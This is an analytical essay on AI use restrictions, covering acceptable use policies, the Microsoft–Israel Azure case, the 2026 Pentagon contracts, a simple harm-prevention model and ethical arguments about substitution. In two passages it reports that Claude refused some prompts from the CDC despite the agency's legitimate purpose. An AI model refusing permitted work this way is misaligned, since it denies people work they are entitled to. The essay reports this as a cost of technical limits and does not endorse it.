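# Do contractual limits on the use of AI models reduce harm or only move responsibility?

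## What use restrictions are and who is bound by them

A use restriction is a contract term that forbids a customer from using a product for stated purposes. AI developers, and the cloud companies that run their models for others, routinely include these terms in their contracts. The forbidden purposes range from spam and cheating on coursework to mass surveillance and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The terms concern both the end use (the purpose a product finally serves) and the end user (the person or organization that finally uses it). Suppliers and their critics disagree over whether such terms reduce harm or only determine who is blamed for it.

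Microsoft's dealings with the Israel Ministry of Defense show why the question is hard. Microsoft sells the ministry software, AI services such as translation, and storage and computing on Azure, its cloud platform. Microsoft (2025) said in a statement of 15 May that its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply to the ministry as they do to any customer. It had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm, and found no breach. It conceded that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it could not see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies support. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using Azure to store data from mass surveillance of civilians, but on 6 August The Guardian reported, citing several people, that an Israeli military unit was using it to store phone calls gathered that way in Gaza and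 the West Bank.

Seven weeks later, the company's president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had found evidence supporting elements of the report and had disabled specific storage and AI services. The evidence came from Microsoft's own business records, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Reviewers did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy, and Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information the company could not access. The Associated Press, in a report carried by SecurityWeek, described the finding more strongly, saying the review had determined that Microsoft's products were helping to carry out mass surveillance of Palestinians.

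The clause had neither prevented the storage nor revealed it, but it did give Microsoft a stated reason to switch services off. Smith did not say whether the unit then continued the same work by other means. If it did, this is a case of substitution, in which a customer carries out the forbidden use through another supplier, its own tools or another account.

### Contract, technical limit, monitoring

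Suppliers have three means of enforcing a restriction, and most combine them. The simplest is the contract. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbids "academic dishonesty", so a student who submits a ChatGPT essay as her own work has broken the rule. But the rule has no effect unless she cares about breaking it or OpenAI finds out and acts.

A technical limit is built into the model or the system that hosts it, and works without the customer's cooperation. A chatbot's refusal is a familiar example. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. The refusals took effect immediately, even though the agency had a legitimate purpose. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026),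 Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

Monitoring means collecting and reviewing evidence of how customers use a product after they receive it. Google's help page for its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes routine monitoring, in which automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, such as attempts to get round safety filters. Google notifies the user in the product or by email and can restrict the account after repeated violations. The user can appeal.

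### From the developer to the person at the keyboard

Several companies may stand between a developer and the person who types the prompts. A cloud host runs the model and rents out access. A reseller handles the sale. An integrator builds the model into a larger system for the final customer, which may be a government agency with thousands of staff. Lawyers call it flow-down when each party passes a contract term on to the next. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers anyone who submits inputs to the company's products, including people who reach Claude through cloud providers, resellers or other firms' applications.

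What Anthropic can do about a breach depends on how the customer gets access to Claude. Anthropic (2024) published terms for customers who use Claude through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models. A version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* covers US agencies that buy through the reseller Carahsoft. The court order describes supply to the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025).

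| Route to the model | Who signs with whom | Who can see prompts | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, through Anthropic's own products | The user accepts Anthropic's terms | Anthropic, which monitors use | Anthropic |
| Google's cloud (2024 terms) | The customer has one agreement with Anthropic and another with Google | Not Anthropic, which receives usage data such as volume | Google, when Anthropic requires it |
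| US agency buying through Carahsoft | The agency accepts Anthropic's terms and places its order with the reseller | Anthropic processes them under a data agreement | Anthropic, as far as federal contract law permits |
| Pentagon, through a contractor's platform | The contractor accepts a usage policy specific to the department | Not Anthropic | Not Anthropic, once the model is in place |

When a customer uses Anthropic's models through Google's cloud, Anthropic might notice a sudden rise in usage but could not tell what the prompts were about. It therefore relies on the customer, who must answer reasonable requests for information about its identity and use and make "reasonable efforts" to hold its own users to the policy. An end user, such as a clerk, may never have dealt with Anthropic.

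If an agency that buys through Carahsoft breaches the terms, Anthropic may suspend or terminate service by giving notice. But Anthropic has also agreed to keep performing while any claim under the contract is pending, so an agency that disputes the breach may be able to keep the service for some time.

The Pentagon arrangement leaves the developer with the least control. The court called the usage policy in that arrangement "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic hands the model to the department or a prime contractor, it cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the scoring tool cannot intervene.

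Other suppliers have agreed different terms with the Pentagon. OpenAI said that it supplies the Pentagon only through the cloud, keeps control of its own safety systems and assigns security-cleared staff to the work. By its account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*, it can independently check compliance by running classifiers, programs that label requests or answers as allowed or forbidden. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, which cites The Information. Suppliers that announce the same forbidden uses can therefore differ greatly in their power to enforce them.

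### How an acceptable use policy is built

Most use restrictions on AI reach customers through an acceptable use policy, the supplier's published list of forbidden uses. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Kevin Klyman, 2024) surveyed the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. These policies are binding because the developer writes them into the terms of service or the model's licence. A model card, by contrast, is a technical description that may name unsuitable uses but is not an enforceable contract. An acceptable use policy also differs from a model behaviour policy, which governs the model's behaviour rather than the user's. A supplier can change either policy without changing the other. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence*, for instance, observes that Anthropic's published "constitution", its statement of how Claude should behave, does not govern the models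 the company supplies to the Pentagon.

Anthropic's current policy has the usual parts. Anthropic states whom the policy covers, then lists prohibitions that apply to every user. It bans designing or producing weapons, writing software for targeting or fire control, and mounting weapons on drones. It also bans tracking people without their consent through their location, biometrics, communications or online activity, and building tools to do so. Anthropic allows some other uses on conditions. For example, a business may use Claude to help screen job applicants or recommend a medical treatment if a qualified person reviews the recommendation and the person affected knows that AI was involved. If Anthropic suspects a violation, it may warn the user, or slow, limit or end their access. Vetted users in fields such as cybersecurity can apply for looser technical safeguards.

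OpenAI's list is similar but requires prior approval for some uses. Customers may not use its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes "without our review and approval", and a business that gives third parties direct access to OpenAI's models needs approval too. According to the company's changelog, until October 2022 developers had to wait for OpenAI to approve their applications. In November 2022 it dropped registration and turned to monitoring. The policy in force since 20 November 2026 again requires approval, for these two groups of customers.

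Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. It bans tracking or monitoring people without their consent, has no clause specifically about weapons, and lets Google make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms.

Government customers often have different restrictions. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* described contractual exceptions for "carefully selected government agencies". By January 2026, its terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic and the Pentagon later disagreed over these two limits, when the Pentagon insisted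 on an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the customer do whatever the law permits.

In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI rules out mass domestic surveillance, the use of force without appropriate human judgment, and uses that evade legal oversight. It does not rule out offensive military operations, and it accepts that it may have limited visibility into how its models are used in highly sensitive settings. OpenAI reported in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that it added explicit language on domestic surveillance that March. The policy on a developer's public website gives little information about what a ministry may do with a model.

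### How far the developers agree

Klyman found 127 distinct restrictions across the 30 policies. All 30 developers prohibited content that breaks the law. Twenty-six explicitly prohibited misinformation and 26 explicitly prohibited harassment, but only seven named weapons and seven named surveillance. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the restrictions, OpenAI's contained 46, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained six. Klyman counted a restriction only where the wording nearly matched his category, so a broad ban on illegal or harmful use could cover some weapons work without being counted as a weapons restriction.

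These differences complicate enforcement for cloud hosts. Klyman counted two policies as agreeing on a category if both prohibited it or neither did. At the time, Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Amazon itself, and Anthropic's policy agreed with each of the other six on fewer than 60 per cent of the categories. To apply every developer's policy, Amazon would have had to enforce several substantially different sets of rules at once. Klyman found little evidence that hosts had built the tools to do so.

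A later paper, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in the terms of five large developers as of November 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence, harm to children and abuse of the platform. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had a section on weapons, and only they had extensive terms on surveillance and criminal justice, though Google had one clause on tracking. A company's terms can also vary by product. The DeepSeek terms in this comparison had no weapons section, but the licence for its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer, restricts military use, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

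Developers' policies thus agree most on conduct that most legal systems already punish, and least on weapons and surveillance, where the likely customer is a state that can often make its own conduct lawful. A customer refused under one developer's policy may find another developer whose policy does not mention the use.

### Two claims about what the limits do

Defenders of use restrictions argue that they change behaviour even when nobody enforces them. Klyman, who is critical of the policies in many respects, expects most companies to comply because a breach exposes them to legal risk, and notes that most users have no interest in producing forbidden content. The restrictions also affect how developers train their models. OpenAI removed some material that violated its usage policies from GPT-4's training data, and Meta trained Llama 2 to avoid risks that match the prohibitions in its licence.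 Others then adopt the same terms, and more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face carried the Llama 2 licence when Klyman wrote. When a violation surfaces, a supplier can stop supply and cite a rule the customer had accepted, as Microsoft did.

Critics argue that use restrictions only move responsibility, changing who takes the blame or pays for a harm but not how likely the harm is. Klyman also makes this case. He describes the policies as a way to shift responsibility and liability from the developer to the user, and suggests that some firms publish them as public relations, since an unenforced policy costs nothing. The contracts partly support this argument. Under the 2024 terms for Google's cloud, a customer must defend Anthropic against third-party claims over use that violates the policy, and pay any judgment. Davidson and colleagues point to xAI's chatbot, Grok, which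 users employed to make sexualised images of women and children in breach of its terms. They cite an outside figure of at least 20,000 images since 25 December 2025, and say that little had been done to stop it, although xAI had said it would suspend offenders.

Military contracts draw sharper versions of the same criticism. The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets of its Pentagon agreement, so the public had to take the company's word for the limits. Axios reported that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said his own employer's deal relied on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

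Both claims can hold at once, for different customers. Klyman thinks the policies may restrain companies, which fear lawsuits, but doubts that they do much to change how the average individual behaves. A government agency doesn't fit either group well. It has lawyers and procedures, and its officials may take a written limit seriously. But Anthropic's terms for federal agencies drop the duty to indemnify, because US law bars agencies from open-ended promises to pay, so the limits shift little of the financial risk to the agency. On classified systems, the supplier may see nothing of how the model is used, so whether the limits restrain the agency depends largely on people the supplier cannot observe.

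## How to estimate the harm a restriction prevents

A use restriction prevents harm if the customer would otherwise have attempted the forbidden use, the limit stops the attempt, and the customer does not get the same result some other way. All three conditions have to hold, so a rough estimate multiplies them:

Harm prevented = p × b × (1 − s) × L

- p is the chance that the customer would attempt the forbidden use if there were no limit.
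- b is the chance that the limit stops the attempt.
- s is the share of the harm that comes back through substitution.
- L is the harm the forbidden use would do, in whatever unit suits the case, such as the number of people wrongly put under surveillance.

The limit can work before or after the customer tries. Call d the chance that it deters the customer from trying at all. If deterrence fails, the supplier has to detect the attempt, with chance v, and then respond soon enough to prevent the harm, with chance r. Together:

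b = d + (1 − d) × v × r

This covers contracts, monitoring and technical limits. A contract clause alone relies mostly on d. Monitoring raises v, but a supplier that reviews its records once a quarter may have a low r. A classifier that blocks a request acts before the customer gets an answer, so r is close to 1 and the harm prevented depends almost entirely on whether the classifier recognises the request.

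Limits also hinder legitimate work, as when Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The net benefit is the harm prevented minus C, the value of the legitimate uses lost. Substitution reduces C too, since a legitimate user who quickly finds another tool loses little.

### Two invented cases

Suppose a government agency buys access to an AI model, and there is a one in five chance (p = 0.2) that the agency would try a forbidden use if nothing stopped it. All the numbers in this example are invented.

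In the first case the supplier writes a clause into the contract and does nothing more. The clause deters few officials (d = 0.1). The supplier cannot see how the agency uses the model, so it learns of a violation only through a leak or a news report (v = 0.05), and half the time it learns too late (r = 0.5). Rivals sell similar models, so most of the harm the clause blocks happens anyway (s = 0.9). Then b = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.1225, and the harm prevented is 0.2 × 0.1225 × 0.1 × L, or about 0.0025 L, which is a quarter of one per cent of the harm at stake.

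In the second case the supplier runs the model on its own servers and monitors its use. Officials know this, which deters some attempts (d = 0.4). The supplier catches most of the rest (v = 0.6) and usually acts in time (r = 0.8). The agency has built its work around the service and would struggle to replace it (s = 0.5). This gives b = 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.688, and the harm prevented is about 0.069 L. That is about 28 times as much as in the first case, because the monitored service is 5.6 times as likely to stop the attempt and the share of stopped harm that stays prevented is five times as large.

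The table swaps one input at a time between the two cases.

| Input swapped | Clause alone, with the monitored service's value | Monitored service, with the clause's value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 L | 0.069 L |
| Deterrence, d | 0.0083 L | 0.053 L |
| Detection, v | 0.0074 L | 0.042 L |
| Timely response, r | 0.0027 L | 0.058 L |
| Substitution, s | 0.012 L | 0.014 L |

Substitution matters most in both columns, especially when it is nearly complete. Cutting s from 0.9 to 0.8 doubles the harm prevented, while cutting it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds only an eighth. A faster response hardly helps the bare clause, because the supplier rarely has anything to respond to.

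p and L do not affect the comparison, since the customer is the same in both cases, but they do determine whether a limit is worth imposing. If L is 100 units, the monitored service prevents about 6.9 units of harm and the clause about 0.25. If monitoring also causes legitimate users to lose 8 units of work, the supplier does better with the clause, provided the clause has almost no downside.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this approach in more detail to cyberattacks. Each of its nine models combines the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack. In seven of the nine, the best AI systems at the time of the experiments raised the estimated risk, and no single factor accounted for the increase. The paper nevertheless advises against using its exact numbers for decisions. The figures above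 are invented, so they are even less suitable for that purpose and are useful mainly for showing which inputs to investigate.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats deterrence and detection as separate, but customers who expect to get away with a violation have less reason to comply. Suppose officials using the monitored service discover that it catches only 5 per cent of attempts. In the table, the lower detection rate alone cuts the harm prevented from 0.069 L to 0.042 L. If deterrence also falls to the bare clause's level, the figure drops to 0.014 L, as large a loss as easy substitution causes. Customers can also overestimate a supplier's monitoring, which deters some violations that its true detection rate would not.

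It also ignores the time a customer needs to switch suppliers. Suppose a surveillance programme would run for three years, doing harm at a steady rate, and switching takes six months. Even if the replacement is perfect, a sixth of the harm never happens, so s cannot exceed 0.83. For the bare clause, that delay alone would raise the harm prevented by two-thirds.

Many forbidden uses consist of repeated acts. If the supplier has a 5 per cent chance of detecting each act, and the chances are independent, it has a 64 per cent chance of detecting at least one of twenty. The customer may have done much of the harm before the supplier detects anything.

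Other effects reach beyond the customer. One supplier's terms can become the norm for others, as Meta's did when developers adopted the Llama 2 licence for thousands of models. A public refusal might prompt a legislature to act, while a published promise might persuade legislators that no law is necessary. It is hard to predict which effect will be larger. The value of s can also exceed 1, which means that the restriction increases harm. This may happen when a customer leaves a monitored service and runs an open-weight model on its own servers.

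### How much harm comes back

American officials often resist cutting off arms sales, arguing that the customer will buy elsewhere. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, tested this claim in its 2023 brief *If we don't sell it, someone else will* by examining two countries whose arms supply the United States had restricted.

Pakistan turned to China, which has provided more than 40 per cent of its arms imports since the 1960s. But during the Cold War China sold it mostly small arms and other less advanced equipment. Pakistan still valued its American F-16 fighters, and made some narrow concessions to the United States to keep them supplied and maintained.

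The United States expelled Turkey from the programme to build the F-35 fighter after Turkey bought a Russian air defence system. Turkey threatened to buy Russian jets instead, but it pressed the United States for more F-16s and held off activating the Russian system. It had built its maintenance and logistics around the F-16, and its other NATO suppliers often suspended sales when the United States did. Over a longer period, though, Turkey did find a substitute. An American embargo from 1975 to 1978 led it to develop its own arms industry, and the share of equipment it bought abroad fell from 70 to 30 per cent in the following decades.

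Substitution in these cases was therefore partial and grew slowly. Two countries are a small sample, and the Stimson Center itself calls for large quantitative studies of what buyers do after a cut in supply. The brief also argues that a narrow condition is less likely than an embargo to drive a buyer away. Unless the customer considers the forbidden use essential, a use restriction should therefore cause less substitution than a refusal to sell, because it leaves the customer free to do everything else with the product.

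AI models may be easier or harder to replace than weapons. The Stimson Center contrasts small arms, which many countries make to a similar standard, with advanced fighters, which few can make. A model that a customer reaches through a standard cloud interface is probably easier to replace, like small arms. One that an integrator has built into a classified system, with its own testing and trained staff, is harder to replace, like an advanced fighter. Even then, a large customer may keep alternatives available, as the Pentagon did by making agreements with OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic.

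### "Someone else will do it"

Suppliers can use substitution as a moral defence. In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he refuses, someone else will do it. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. In the terms used here, the scientist claims that s = 1, so his refusal would prevent nothing.

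Glover noted that the argument that someone else will do it anyway seems to excuse almost anything, since someone will always take a job as a hired killer. Yet anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find it hard to refute. Asking what would happen if everybody took the job doesn't help, because a fair description of the act has to include the fact that someone else would otherwise take it. The question then returns to the consequences of one person's choice.

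Glover was less sympathetic to the argument that a person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each with a hundred beans on their plate. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but together the bandits take everyone's lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a company that supplies one of many parts of a surveillance system cannot count its contribution as zero. However, this reasoning does not address contributions that someone else would make instead, which can be large.

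Glover's main reply to the scientist was that his choice has side effects. If he refuses, he can look for more useful work, may influence colleagues, and can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover called these spirals. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Suppliers' refusals to sell could spread in a similar way, and so could their decisions to sell. But Glover accepted that side effects do not always settle the matter. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do no harm on balance by taking the job.

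Some people would refuse anyway. Glover discussed a principle from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a lie may come into the world, but not through me. He admired people who live by it but doubted that it makes their choices right, because keeping themselves free of wrongdoing may harm others. A supplier can adopt the principle as a reason not to take part in surveillance or killing. If s is 1, though, its refusal changes who takes part but does not help the victims.

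Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, offered a different reply. He agreed that an act harms people only if they would have suffered less without it, but argued that an act can be wrong even if it harms no one in this sense. If two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him, neither shot makes a difference to whether he dies. It would be absurd to conclude that neither person did wrong, since together they killed him. Two suppliers are in a similar position if each excuses a sale by saying that the other would have made it. Each may be right, but the customer would go without the product if both refused to sell.

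Parfit later changed his mind. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that we never need to appeal to what people do together, and that we should judge an act by its expected effects, given the evidence available. He imagined miners trapped by rising water in one of two shafts, when we can't tell which. Closing the first gate saves ten people if they are in the first shaft, but nobody if they are in the second. Closing the second gate does the opposite. Closing a third gate saves nine in either case. We should close the third, even though we know that one of the other gates would save more.

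Judging a sale by its expected effects seriously weakens the argument that a rival would have made it anyway, because the supplier rarely knows that s = 1. If it is 80 per cent sure that a rival would replace its sale completely, and otherwise expects no replacement, it should use s = 0.8, which leaves a fifth of the harm counting against the sale. Barry and Øverland make a similar point in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*. In their example, Tom and fifty others shovel garden waste into a lake. The water rises and drowns a man on an island, as it would have done without Tom's share. A sceptic can say that Tom did nothing wrong if he knew his share would make no difference, but if he was unsure, he had a reason to stop.

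The careers organisation 80,000 Hours once used the replacement argument as a partial defence of taking potentially harmful jobs, and later apologised for presenting it too simply. Its article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) explains that an employer may not find a replacement, or may find a worse one, so refusing a job can prevent a large harm even if it prevents only half of the total.

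### When substitution excuses a supplier

A supplier's strongest defence is that nobody is worse off than if another supplier had taken its place. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, makes this case for an engineer who joins a petrochemical company and gives much of her salary to charity. If someone else would have taken the job and the company would have emitted as much carbon dioxide, she has made nobody worse off, and the donations are a gain. He does not extend the defence to "reprehensible" careers such as contract killing. An AI company might similarly argue that a military customer will get a model anyway, so it is better to sell one with limits than to let a rival sell one without them. This is a good argument for selling if the company is right about the rival and its limits work.

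But the company has to know a great deal to make that argument. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the political theorist James Christensen lists what an arms exporter would need to know: how much of each product the customer wants and when, whether other sellers can supply it in time, whether their governments might refuse or revoke export licences, and what those sellers charge. If the exporter charges less, the sale can increase the harm even if the customer would have bought elsewhere, because the customer can spend the savings on more weapons.

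Britain's sales of tear gas to Hong Kong show how easily a seller can skip these questions. After Hong Kong police used British-made tear gas on protesters in 2014, Philip Hammond, then Britain's foreign secretary, said that the police could have bought it from the United States. The following year the government licensed a British firm to sell Hong Kong unlimited quantities of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment. Christensen points out that the value of sales under this type of licence is not recorded. A government that does not know how much a customer has bought under its licence cannot plausibly claim to know that the sales make no difference. The same largely applies to an AI supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its model.

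In *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, Christensen also asks whether the seller would have refused if the sale had been likely to make a difference. A seller that would have gone ahead anyway is using the claim that someone else would have supplied the weapons as a convenient justification. Some harms also add up across sellers. Victims of an oppressive government may reasonably take a sale to it as a sign that the seller does not care about them, and Christensen observes that this applies even to offers. A government that buys weapons from one country will not buy the same weapons from another, but several countries can make offers at once, and each offer further insults the victims.

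Judged by consequences, then, substitution excuses a supplier if it has good evidence that the customer would get an equivalent product at about the same time and price, with no better safeguards, and if its own sale would not encourage others. The existence of rivals is not enough evidence. Substitution also does not excuse leaving out a limit that would be almost no burden, since even a small chance of preventing a serious harm justifies including it.

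### Why few reported violations prove little

A low count of violations can mean either that customers comply with a restriction or that the supplier cannot see what they do, so judging a restriction by the count can mislead. In the invented cases, with 1,000 customers like the agency above, 180 attempt the forbidden use under the bare clause, and the supplier detects nine of them. Under the monitored service, 120 attempt it, and the supplier detects 72. The monitored service prevents more attempts but produces eight times as many reported violations.

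Now suppose a different set of 1,000 customers uses the monitored service, and only 2.5 per cent of them would attempt the forbidden use without a limit. Deterrence reduces attempts to 15, and the supplier detects nine. It also detected nine under the bare clause, when there were twelve times as many attempts. The supplier therefore can't tell from detections alone how many attempts there were. Microsoft ran into this problem when its first review of the Israel Ministry of Defense found no breach.

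A supplier that knows its detection rate, v, can estimate the number of attempts by dividing the number of detected violations by v. It can measure v by planting test violations and recording the share its monitoring catches. If it plants 50 and catches none, v is probably below 6 per cent, at least for violations like the ones it planted. It can measure r by recording how long it takes to act after an alert.

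The other inputs are harder to estimate because they concern what would have happened otherwise. Estimating s requires knowing what customers do after a supplier cuts them off, which suppliers may not know or, like Microsoft, may not say. In the monitored case, raising s from 0.5 to 0.95 cuts the estimate of harm prevented by nine-tenths, even though the supplier's records would look the same.

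## Writing the restriction: the wording of the Pentagon contracts

A supplier can count violations of a restriction only if the contract makes clear what a violation is. The Pentagon's AI contracts of 2026 often leave this unclear, partly because the Pentagon wanted suppliers to stop imposing their own lists of banned uses. In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

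The Pentagon had made this demand before the memorandum. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing in autumn 2025 whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped all but two. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has since drafted a similar clause for its own contracts.

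A clause that forbids only what the law already forbids prevents harm only when it makes an agency obey a law it would otherwise have broken. It has no effect on uses that are harmful but legal, which were the uses Anthropic was most worried about.

### The three texts

Anthropic's restrictions are the shortest. The court quotes the company as saying that its usage policy for Pentagon work has always "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". In its legal complaint, Anthropic adds that the ban covers autonomous warfare "without human oversight". *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the chief executive's public explanation of the company's position, is not contract language, but it describes fully autonomous weapons as systems that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and choose and attack targets automatically.

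OpenAI published excerpts from its own agreement with the Pentagon. The text of 28 February first allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". It then says that the system will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", or take over other high-stakes decisions that need a person's approval under the same rules. It rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities", meaning the constitutional, statutory and executive rules listed just before. It also bars using the system for domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police, and other laws allow it.

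OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 2 March the company added two sentences. One states that, consistent with applicable laws, the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. In the other, the department "understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by buying or using commercial data about them.

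OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that military intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services without a new agreement, but it published no clause saying so. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, told The Intercept that he did not believe the contract contained such a clause.

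The wording of Google's contract is public only through press reports. The company confirmed in April that it had signed an agreement for classified work, and The Information reported some of the terms. As quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026), the contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system is "not intended for, and should not be used for" two purposes: mass surveillance within the United States, and autonomous weapons, which includes choosing their targets. The sentence ends with the qualifier "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making".

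| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the wording | Court record and company statements | Excerpts published by OpenAI | Press reports |
| Surveillance | Prohibits mass surveillance of Americans | Prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through bought data | Says the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance |
| Weapons | Prohibits lethal autonomous warfare | Prohibits independent control of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires a human | Says the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight |
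| Role of existing law | The bans apply even to lawful uses | Law and policy define most of the limits | Any lawful purpose is allowed |
| Supplier's veto | No known term | No term in the excerpts | Expressly denied for lawful decisions |

Even less is public about the later agreements. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals for its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The announcement, *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies*, gives the purpose as "lawful operational use" and quotes no clauses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia kept any restrictions of their own, or whether OpenAI's February and March wording still applies.

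### A prohibition or a statement of intention

Contract drafters normally use "shall not" to create a duty and "should not" to make a recommendation. "Not intended for" is weaker still. It describes the product, as a model card does, so a customer who uses the product differently has not obviously broken a promise. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* accordingly treats Google's wording as advisory. A court might give the words some effect because both parties agreed to them, but Google would have to argue that they create a duty, which plainer language would have stated.

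OpenAI's March additions have a milder form of the same weakness. The first sentence is a prohibition, but the second, which covers commercial data, records how the department understands the first. If that understanding later changed, OpenAI would have to show that the original one still bound the department. Using "This limitation prohibits" in the second sentence would have avoided the problem.

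### "Intentionally"

The most contested word in OpenAI's text is "intentionally". In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Jessica Tillipman (2026), a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, argues that the word makes compliance depend on how officials describe a task rather than on what the task does. A search for foreign agents might produce detailed profiles of thousands of Americans. If the contract covers only deliberate monitoring, the department can call those profiles a by-product.

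American intelligence agencies have long relied on this distinction. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of an agency that taps an undersea cable to look for al-Qaeda messages and picks up data on millions of Americans. In the post's summary, the law forbids the agency to seek such data in bulk but lets it keep what it obtains "incidentally" and search that data for particular people. EFF, a digital rights group, objects to the word "deliberate" in the second sentence for the same reason.

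Tillipman suggests that the contract could either define domestic surveillance to include by-products the user could foresee, or require special handling whenever the system produces information about identifiable Americans. Without either change, she warns, the qualifier "may swallow the prohibition".

### Terms that nobody defined

Anthropic's wording depends on the meaning of "mass surveillance" rather than on intent. Benjamin Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supports Anthropic's lawsuit but points out that American surveillance law has no such category. Some kinds of mass surveillance are legal, such as using cameras outside the Pentagon to compare every visitor's face with pictures of known terrorists, or filming road traffic from aircraft. Intercepting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants is plainly illegal. Since the Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses,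 Anthropic's ban must cover some lawful surveillance, but the company has not said which.

Wittes considered tying the ban to surveillance that Congress has specifically authorised. He rejected this because the main statute deals largely with communications, so the ban would miss medical records, bank transactions and satellite images. He instead proposed a ban on covertly gathering bulk data of any type about Americans without a warrant or other legal process. His version would not restrict analysis of data the government already holds.

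OpenAI's terms raise the same issue. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Jake Laperruque (2026) explains that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching it afterwards. The laws named in the contract generally don't define "tracking" or "monitoring", and OpenAI has not indicated that the contract does. The excerpts also don't define what would make monitoring "unconstrained".

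Weapons terms are no clearer. Wittes quotes the UN's disarmament office as saying that there is no commonly agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls the lack of agreement a critical gap that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed. Google's clause adds another undefined standard, "appropriate" oversight.

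Vague wording reduces both deterrence and the chance of a timely response in the earlier formula, even if no one goes to court. A supplier that is unsure whether a judge would agree with its reading has less reason to risk suspending a large customer, and an official who wants to comply can't tell where the limit is.

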